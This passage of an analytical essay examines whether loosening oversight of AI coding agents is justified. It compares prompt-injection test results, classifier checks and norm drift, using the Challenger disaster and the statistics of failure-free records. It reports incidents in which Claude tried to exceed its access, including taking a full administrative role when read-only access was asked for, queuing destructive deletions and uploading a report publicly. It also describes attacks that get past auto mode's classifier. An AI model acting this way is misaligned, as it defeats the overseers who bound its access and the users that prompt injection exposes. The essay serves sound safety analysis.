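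The more serious objection is that success rates measure usefulness, while the main worry about autonomy is rare harm. Suppose that staff gave Claude 1,000 hard tasks in August and another 1,000 in December, and it completed 300 the first time and 600 the second. If it also destroyed something important once in August and three times in December, its success rate doubled but serious accidents tripled, and the success rate alone would not show that increase.

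The fall in interventions has the same weakness. Anthropic found that Claude Code users in general interrupt most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude is slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. None of these reasons is clearly about preventing damage, although "excessive" may cover some cases. People could therefore intervene much less often and still prevent the same amount of harm.

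To answer the objection, Anthropic would have to publish accident rates for these sessions and have people judge at least a sample of the sessions. Without that, the internal figures are good evidence that Claude became more useful to Anthropic's staff, but weak evidence that it became safer.

### Better models and better safeguards

Tests of attacks on agents come closer to measuring safety. Auto mode defends against prompt injection with both a classifier and software that scans what Claude's tools bring back, such as a web page, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. To succeed, an attacker has to fool Claude and also get the resulting action past the classifier.

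Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well agents resist such attacks, and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times per model. In a real setting, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details.

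| Models | Mode | Automated check on actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | Yes | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Bypass mode | No | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | Yes | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Full Access | No | 19.03% |

In bypass mode, 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three Claude models. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop and the test can't show how much protection it adds. The automated check mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut successful attacks from about 137 in 720 to 42.

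The comparison between the two companies is less reliable than the low rates for Claude. Anthropic paid for the test and was about to make auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for every model, so the protections in each company's browser extension weren't tested. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

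A larger problem is that Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models in the table. Resisting old attacks is a real test of a new model, but an attacker can study the new model and design new attacks. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI security. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and had responded to Anthropic's original claim by writing that he "would love to believe" it.

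Another reason for care is that resistance to prompt injection seems to depend heavily on how an attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of the attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly through chat. It failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how an attacker would normally reach an agent. The chat result is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely be given web access.

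There is better evidence that Anthropic can improve its classifier against attacks it hasn't seen. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's first attacks, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic never had access to. On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic describes three occasions inside the company when auto mode stopped Claude. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use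 a role with full administrative control.

These are successes for auto mode, as Anthropic says, but Claude proposed all three actions while working for the people who know it best. Nearly all the protection against prompt injection came from the models, with little added by the classifier, but here the models failed and the classifier was essential. Anthropic also chose the examples, and a list of actions that the classifier stopped can't include any that it missed.

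Together, these results are a decent reason to let agents do more with an automated check than they did two years ago. They are a weaker reason to run agents with no check at all. People who do that also can't have relied on this evidence, since bypass mode was already common in June, before Trajectory Labs ran its test.

### Learning from gradual use

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system while it is still fairly weak, watches how people use and misuse it, and fixes what goes wrong before releasing a stronger one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Hilton defended WebGPT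 on similar grounds, and so did Anthropic when it released computer use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a broader version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but over decades, as people learned to use them. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

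Some of their examples show why use can reveal problems that tests miss. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor no longer needed the warning. More testing on the same records would not have exposed this. The example also shows the risk of learning from use, since errors in a hospital can harm patients.

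Narayanan and Kapoor reject the extremes of leaving every safety decision to the AI and having a person approve every action. They think approving every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes "a rubber stamp" or loses business to a competitor with a less safe system. Anthropic's later experiment with paid testers fits the prediction about rubber-stamping well.

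They don't conclude that people should stop supervising AI, and they list many methods from other fields that fall between the extremes. An organisation can audit a system before and during use, monitor it and step in when it behaves unexpectedly, or install "circuit breakers" that stop it automatically at a set limit. It can give a system access only to what its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, and design actions so that people can undo them. They also mention using one AI model to judge the actions of another, which is roughly what auto mode does. Removing permission prompts follows their advice only if the developer also adds several of these methods.

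Narayanan and Kapoor expect a "natural check" on giving up too much control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. In each round of development, companies let the cars drive in slightly more realistic conditions, collected data and improved the technology. The process took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Waymo was cautious and did better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence.

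Anthropic's February 2026 study offers some support for the idea of a natural check. Claude scored agents' actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups of actions scored high on both. For instance, automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. According to a February 2025 paper, companies had also held back from letting agents buy things by themselves because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. But Claude's scores are rough estimates, and Anthropic expects agents with both high risk and high autonomy to become more common.

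The natural check also works unevenly. A user whose agent deletes their files will probably tighten its settings, but if the agent leaks the details of the user's customers, most of the harm falls on people who never chose those settings. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that in other industries, such as mining and meatpacking, companies have often competed by cutting safety when others bore the harm, and that regulation ended these races by making companies pay for it. They credit the market for safety in self-driving cars, but the threat of losing a licence was also partly responsible.

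Agents have also spread much faster than driverless cars did. Auto mode went from a research preview to the default for most individual and team customers in under five months. That may not be too fast, because most coding mistakes do less harm than car crashes and a popular product produces a lot of evidence in a week. But a developer can only learn from the failures it hears about. A car crash is obvious, while a user whose agent has leaked a password may never find out, or may blame the leak on something else.

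*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes the belief that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that the essay moves too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. The second criticism matters for iterative deployment, because people can learn from small failures how to prevent large ones only if both are of the same kind. A programmer whose agent deletes a test file learns to keep backups, which would help if the agent later deleted a database, but not if a much stronger agent learned to hide what it was doing.

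Kapoor and Narayanan have since clarified, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that slow adoption limits AI's effects on jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new ability at once. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they worry about schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences. They propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they similarly want institutions to react quickly to effects that nobody could foresee, and not to count on predicting or preventing them all. This is a reasonable plan for recoverable harm, but somebody has to build the defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US government has done little.

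### The argument against full autonomy

The sharpest opposition to learning by gradual release concerns its last step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should never hand over control completely. Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote the paper, and two of them published their warning about overseers losing their skills a year later. The researchers described five levels of agent, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code, and examined how each level affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety.

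They found that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with each level of autonomy, as people give up more control. Some benefits grow too, including efficiency and help for users. But they saw "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms in full autonomy, so they preferred semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argued against full autonomy a few months later.

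Critics' best argument against learning gradually through trial and error is that it depends on people being able to correct mistakes. An agent that can write any code might create a process that gets around the limits its developers set, including the ones they would need to stop it and correct the mistake.

The paper defines full autonomy in two ways, and how much it rules out depends on which definition one uses. In its table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if the model creates and runs new code. ChatGPT has met that definition since Code Interpreter was released in March 2023, and so has nearly every coding agent since. Elsewhere the paper limits the term to systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Code Interpreter is acceptable under this definition because its sandbox was such a constraint, but an agent in bypass mode on a user's own computer comes close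 to what Mitchell and colleagues oppose. The second definition is more useful because a sandbox can limit what an agent's code does. If the sandbox has no internet connection, for example, the agent can't send data out through it just by writing cleverer code, unless it finds a flaw in the sandbox itself.

Mitchell and colleagues based their conclusions on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and didn't measure how often agents cause harm. Their analysis indicates whether risk rises or falls but not by how much, so it can't settle whether a particular increase in autonomy is worthwhile. They close with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is a powerful argument for keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear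 war, but those people were trained, knew what was at stake and had a second source of information. Someone approving a one-line command often has none of these advantages, so the example supports well-designed checkpoints more than it supports permission prompts.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay suggests a different objection, although they don't discuss this paper. They call a government restriction more "extraordinary" if it targets harms that people anticipate but haven't yet seen, and they want stronger reasons for it when less restrictive measures are available. A legal ban on developing fully autonomous agents would target harms not yet seen. Supporters of a ban could answer that waiting for demonstrated harm makes little sense if the harm is losing the ability to intervene.

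Anthropic's February study cites the 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues and is close to a reply to it. Anthropic argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Mitchell and colleagues never demanded approval of each action, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. They asked for meaningful oversight, reliable ways to override an agent and the ability to say "no".

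Anthropic's standard is also stricter than some of the practices the company now makes easy. When Kai Zhou left his agent at Nuro working overnight, he was presumably asleep for much of that time and unable to monitor it. The run met Anthropic's standard only if an automated classifier counts as a person's means of intervening.

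## How can standards loosen without anyone deciding to loosen them?

Defenders of greater autonomy say that people relaxed their standards because they had evidence. The rival explanation is norm drift, and its best-documented example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

### The seal that hot gas was not meant to reach

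Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Every joint had two rings, so the second could hold if the first leaked. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 pressure test, when the metal parts of a joint bent apart instead of pressing together, which loosened the rings' grip just after ignition. Thiokol didn't think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. A 1979 Marshall memo called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", and the Commission found no reply to it. The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and the rings soon began to show damage.

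| When | Damage or finding | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring might not work as a backup | Listed the joint as having no backup; NASA waived its own requirement for one in March 1983 |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Recorded that this was "not a constraint to future launches" |
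| January 1985 | In the coldest launch so far, gas got past several primary rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches; gas also eroded its backup | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" in July, then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s |

Thiokol had engineering reasons for accepting the damage in 1984. It calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. A year later, gas eroded a ring to nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA's booster manager at Marshall, Lawrence Mulloy, had an explanation for this too. He said the pressure in a leak check had been too low to reveal that the ring would never seal, and that later flights would be checked at a higher pressure.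 Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, put it to him that if the analysis was wrong for one kind of joint, it was also suspect for the other kind, which had failed on *Challenger*.

Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. Raising the pressure made the check more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. At the lower pressures, only one ring in the main joints showed damage in the first nine flights. After the increase, more than half of flights had damage there. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure to be sure that the rings passed the test. Their decision was conscientious, but it made ring damage, a warning sign, so common that people got used to it.

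### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest launch so far, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past several rings. Thiokol had since tested whether a ring stayed in contact with the metal when a joint opened. At 100°F it did, but at 50°F it lost contact and had not regained it after ten minutes.

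That evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone against launching below 53°F. According to testimony collected by the Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past rings on a 75°F day. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

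Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". After about half an hour, Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

Lund later testified that Marshall had always required Thiokol to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His engineers couldn't prove it, because the shuttle had returned safely from earlier flights on which rings had leaked. Lund said he didn't notice the change until several days later.

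Even the engineers' limit of 53°F was partly a product of the drift. It was the coldest temperature at which a leaking joint had survived, and nobody had shown that the joint was safe at that temperature. Both sides were arguing from a record of flights on which the seal had failed by the original standard.

### Mostly by the book

The Commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it held that they knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule, but found that they had largely followed them.

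The Commission's report largely supports her. NASA had a category for parts without a backup, a procedure for waiving the backup requirement and a series of reviews before each flight, and its managers used all three. Marshall's definition of a launch constraint allowed a flight to go ahead if there was "sufficient rationale", so waiving the constraint six times before *Challenger*'s launch was within the rules. The official who approved the 1983 waiver testified, probably sincerely, that people had thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

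However, Marshall didn't report the launch constraint to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, as NASA required, and the officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch had never heard of the constraint or the waivers. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Following the rules more strictly might therefore have prevented the accident, but it would not by itself have restored the original standard, because the rules let managers accept a known defect as long as somebody wrote down a reason.

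### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in Vaughan's work and later studies of accidents: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Each of their historical cases highlights one or two, but they claim that the leading AI companies have all four at once. Their paper is about the development of powerful AI in general, and its evidence is much stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

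Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle. At NASA, the pressure came from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face commercial competition and a rivalry between the United States and China that together have few precedents outside wartime, and that people who urge caution now carry the burden of proof. The competition is obvious, but the shift in the burden of proof is less obvious, because three of the four works the paper cites for it date from 2018 or earlier. One is a mathematical model of a hypothetical race. Such works can explain why a company might cut corners, but they can't show that one did so in 2025. A decision made under pressure also isn't necessarily wrong. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make auto mode the default, but it also had an experiment in which the classifier beat the average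 reviewer.

False assurance means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. According to Barkett and colleagues, when a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people take this to vindicate both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. They call the inference "logically invalid", which goes too far, since an uneventful record is some evidence of safety, though often much less than people assume. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues provides direct but slight evidence of this mechanism among users, as participants became much worse at catching hidden defects after the agent had got a single task right.

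Barkett and colleagues' best evidence about developers is testimony. They write that several researchers who left AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, have described standards eroding as successive releases caused no visible trouble. Insiders are well placed to see this, but those who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff, and colleagues who thought the standards were fine had less reason to speak publicly.

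Structural secrecy occurs when safety information doesn't reach the people who could act on it, even though nobody is deliberately hiding it. The paper's example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Treating every small fault as a possible crisis would have been unworkable, so the operators had become used to handling faults informally, and nobody considered them together. In AI companies, according to the paper, safety staff's concerns "may not reach or influence" release decisions. Outsiders can rarely observe whether this happens, so the claim is tentative.

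The public resignations that the paper does cite fit a different failure, in which leaders hear concerns and disagree with them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and complained that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. He was senior enough to take his concerns to the company's leaders, so it is more likely that they disagreed with him than that they never heard him. NASA's kind of secrecy is easier to imagine at companies that use agents, where the people responsible for security may never see Claude Code's notice about auto mode.

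Barkett and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, as an example of how independent oversight erodes. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and managers at the agency had overruled its engineers. The Commission noted a similar gap on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run many of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

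Of the four claims, this is the best-documented description of how AI companies work, but "erosion" is the wrong word for it. Boeing's regulator was once more independent, whereas AI developers started with almost no outside oversight and now let some outsiders test their models, though often on the developers' terms. Barkett and colleagues' better argument is that expertise in the newest models accumulates inside the companies that build them. If so, an outside examiner could fall further behind each year even with the same access.

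### A boundary nobody can see

Vaughan's theory is about organisations, but individual programmers make many of the decisions about agents when they choose their own settings. An account by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen fits those decisions better. His 1997 paper on risk management describes people at work as moving within a space with three edges. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second makes the work unbearable, and crossing the third leads to an accident. Managers push everyone away from the first edge by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from the second by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third.

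People notice the first two edges long before they reach them, because they can see the accounts and feel tired. The edge of safe performance is usually invisible until someone crosses it. Rasmussen added that having several defences makes this worse. If somebody weakens one of a plant's defences, nothing happens, because the others still hold. Several people can each weaken a different one for sensible local reasons, without knowing about one another, until an ordinary mistake gets through all the defences.

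Suppose a small company lets its programmers use an agent under three protections. The agent asks before each command, it runs in a sandbox, and the company backs up its database every night. One programmer allows all Python commands because the prompts are slowing her down. A colleague turns off the sandbox's network restrictions so that the agent can install a package. Someone in another office reduces the backups to once a week to save money. Each of them can point to weeks without a problem. Together, their changes mean the agent could destroy a week of customers' orders, although nobody decided to allow that.

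Rasmussen doubted that more rules would solve this, because the pressures continue after a safety campaign ends. He wanted organisations to show people where safe performance ends and let them practise working near that limit. The company in the example might do this by planting a destructive command in a copy of its system and seeing what stops it.

Rasmussen's model is limited as an explanation of what has happened with agents because it predicts which way people will tend to move, but not where safe operation ends or whether they are near that point. A user who stops approving harmless commands is moving in the direction he predicted, and may still be safe.

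Standards can also change as new people replace the old ones. In a 1995 essay, the marine biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline" among fisheries scientists. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses against them. Stocks were lower when the next generation started, and that lower level became the new normal. Each scientist could be accurate about the decline during their own career while the profession forgot how many fish there had once been.

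Something like this could easily happen with coding agents, whose users turn over much faster than fisheries scientists. A programmer who first opened Claude Code in November 2026 began in auto mode, and may think of approving each command as an unusual precaution. She hasn't lowered her standards, because she never had the older ones. She also wouldn't guess from the name "Manual" that the mode requiring those approvals was once the default. Pauly described a risk but didn't measure it, and nobody seems to have surveyed new and experienced agent users about what they consider normal. But if his idea applies, asking experienced users whether they have become careless would miss much of the change.

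### Are people worse at noticing gradual change?

All these accounts depend on people accepting in small steps what they would reject in one. A well-known series of experiments appeared to confirm that people do this. In the first, Gino and Bazerman (2009, *When misconduct goes unnoticed*) showed 76 people pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the amount. Participants could reject the estimate and earn nothing, or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth and earn 4% of the estimate. A computer checked one decision in ten, and participants lost $5 if they had approved an estimate outside that range. Approving a $14 estimate therefore paid 56 cents and carried an average penalty of 50 cents.

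Half of the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw them rise gradually, by about 40 cents a round, to the same $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, but the gradual group approved 52% of them and the other group approved 24%. In a second experiment with 74 people, the rates were 43% and 12%. The gradual group also gave higher estimates of their own afterwards, averaging $11.14 compared with $10.23 in the other group, as if they had partly come to believe the inflated numbers.

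These results are now weak evidence. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Francesca Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data.

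Other experiments have had mixed results. In four studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people who had got away with small infractions found it easier to justify larger ones. But in another four, reported in PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017), people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it step by step. All of this research is also about dishonesty, so it may not apply to programmers who stop reading prompts, since they aren't cheating anyone.

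The evidence that standards drift in small steps comes mainly from the histories of organisations. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of normalized deviance in all of these industries, so *Challenger* is hard to dismiss as a one-off. But investigators look most closely at organisations where something has gone wrong, and few people write about workplaces that rightly relaxed a rule. Barkett and colleagues accept that their own three cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

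### "It worked last time"

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He starts from the premise that a system's designers shouldn't trust a language model, because it may not follow its instructions, especially when an attacker has planted text for it to read. Yet he sees more and more products in which a model's output leads directly to consequential actions. This usually goes well, and vendors and customers become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

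In a short post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) connected the essay to his own worry that people might not care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines, which it had not yet done. The worry is reasonable, since a vulnerability that nobody has exploited looks much like one that doesn't exist. But people could say the same about any danger that hasn't materialised, including imaginary ones, so the worry needs evidence that the weakness is real. Rehberger provides such evidence by building working attacks. His 2024 demonstration against computer use showed that the weakness existed, whether or not any criminal had exploited it.

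Rehberger's description applies well to a user who runs an agent in bypass mode with access to her email, but it is less fair to a company that assumes someone will eventually fool the model and limits what the model can do when that happens. Auto mode is somewhere in between. Anthropic doesn't trust Claude's judgement alone, but the classifier that checks Claude is another language model, so a customer who relies on it is still trusting the kind of component that Rehberger says designers shouldn't trust.

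Willison's own habits show how hard it is to tell drift from learning, even in one careful person. Dustycloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* sets two of his statements side by side. In the earlier one, his "golden rule" for serious work was that he wouldn't add any code to a project unless he could explain exactly what it did. About a year later he admitted that, as coding agents became more reliable, he had stopped reviewing every line they wrote, "even for my production level stuff". He is an expert who has used these tools heavily, so he may well be right. But his old rule required him to understand the code even if it was likely to be correct. He also doesn't seem to have said beforehand how reliable an agent would have to be for him to stop reviewing every line.

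### When caution has to justify itself

GitLab, which sells software development tools, has written the change in the burden of proof into its playbook for working with agents. In the playbook, autonomy widens in stages. An agent first makes suggestions, then acts with a person's approval, and eventually runs by itself within set limits while people handle exceptions. The playbook says that once a step has met the threshold for the next stage, "the burden flips", and the team should ask at regular reviews why autonomy hasn't widened instead of whether it should.

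This resembles Lund's position, but GitLab asks for a written threshold, which Thiokol's managers didn't have. The team must first set the threshold, such as a success rate over a certain number of cases, and then measure whether the agent meets it. The playbook says autonomy should be widened on "evidence, not hope" and warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none.

The playbook is weaker on what comes afterwards. It gives no matching threshold for taking autonomy away, and a question that comes up at every review can wear people down. Suppose that an agent succeeds 99% of the time at changing customers' billing records, but a rare mistake would be very expensive, so a person really should keep approving the changes. If each quarterly review has a 10% chance of wrongly dropping the approval, and nobody ever restores it, the chance that it is gone after two years is

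1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

No single review was reckless. The team could avoid most of this drift by recording why approval is required and reconsidering the requirement only when something relevant has changed.

In GitLab's own example, agents at one company were producing code faster than people could review it, and engineers found it tedious to review yet another machine-written change. An early attempt at automated review was noisy and lost their trust. The company then tried other tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and expanded their use. Production pressure started the change, and evidence seems to have determined how far it went. Finding production pressure therefore doesn't rule out the rival explanation, that standards loosened because the evidence justified it.

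### Where the comparison with NASA fails

The biggest difference is that NASA had a standard to deviate from, while no comparable specification existed for AI agents. NASA's engineers had specified that gas should not reach the rings, and its written requirements called for a backup, so the erosion of 1981 was a recognizable departure. People who cared about AI safety disagreed in 2021 about whether a weak model should browse the web at all, and products included permission prompts before anyone had established how much protection they gave.

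Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse, because without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, and practices that would otherwise look deviant become normal. That is plausible, but it also makes deviance difficult to prove, since a critic has to say what people deviated from. Developers' own statements, such as OpenAI's that the burden of proof should rise with capability, are a better standard than Tegmark's list. So is ordinary security practice, which included distrusting outside input and giving each program only the access it needs long before language models existed. Rehberger's complaint is strong because he can appeal to that practice, while someone who objects only that users no longer approve each command has much less to appeal to.

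Agents also give people more chances to learn than the shuttle did. NASA had flown only 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last, and a serious seal failure would probably destroy the vehicle. Coding agents make small mistakes every day, and millions of people see them and complain. But shuttle engineers could take a booster apart and measure the erosion in thousandths of an inch. Barkett and colleagues point out that odd behaviour in a model is harder to measure and often hard to tell from normal behaviour, so people may understand fewer of the warning signs even if they see more of them.

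They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety staff departures and changes to safety policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose a test based on the timing of policy revisions. Until someone runs it, their theory is a reason to look for drift but doesn't show that drift has occurred.

They also concede that AI developers are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were. The companies employ safety teams, publish research on how their models might fail and warn customers about their own products. This should count in the developers' favour, but NASA's history suggests not relying on it too heavily. Thiokol's engineers knew about the problem with the rings, and Marshall waived a launch constraint, which was a formal warning, on flight after flight. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book, NASA lost a second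 shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* recounts that foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights and that people had come to regard this as normal over time.

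## What does a record without disaster prove?

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the space shuttle had returned safely from all 24 of its missions, and NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. But even if one flight in eight ended in disaster, 24 safe returns in a row would have had a 4% chance of happening. The record was some evidence of safety, but far too little to support the managers' figure. Coding agents have much longer records, which can support much stronger claims if they are what they seem.

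### The rule of three

After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three". If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is close to e⁻³, or 5%, and a higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely.

Suppose an agent has run for 10,000 sessions and never destroyed anything important. Its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the developer then releases it to customers who run a million sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate may be zero, but 10,000 clean sessions can't rule out a rate that high.

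One person's experience rules out much less. A programmer who has used bypass mode for 500 sessions without an accident can be confident only that accidents happen in fewer than 3 sessions in 500. At five sessions a day, that rate could still mean an accident every five or six weeks.

### When a clean record should persuade

It often helps to compare how well two possible failure rates would have predicted the record. Suppose a developer thinks its agent fails either once in a million sessions or once in 10,000. The chance of 10,000 clean sessions is 99% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher rate, so a clean record is about 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the higher rate nine times as likely as the lower one should still think it more than three times as likely after seeing this record.

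A run of 100,000 clean sessions has a 90% chance of occurring under the lower rate and a 0.0045% chance under the higher one, so the record favours the lower rate by about 20,000 to 1. The same sceptic should now change their mind and consider the lower rate over 2,000 times as likely as the higher one.

| Clean sessions | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million sessions | Odds favouring 1 in a million over 1 in 10,000 |
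|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 | 10⁴³ to 1 |

The last figure in the table is not credible, because the assumptions are far more likely than 1 in 10⁴³ to contain a mistake. Past a certain point, a developer learns more from checking the assumptions than from collecting more sessions.

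A clean record can also rule out a high failure rate without distinguishing between low ones. A hundred thousand sessions without a failure all but exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, but such a record is only 1.1 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 10 million as it is if the rate is 1 in a million. The difference between those two rates may not matter if the failure is a lost draft, but it matters a great deal if the failure is the loss of a hospital's records.

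### Changed conditions, shared faults and unnoticed failures

These calculations assume that conditions stay constant, that trials are independent and that somebody notices each failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents.

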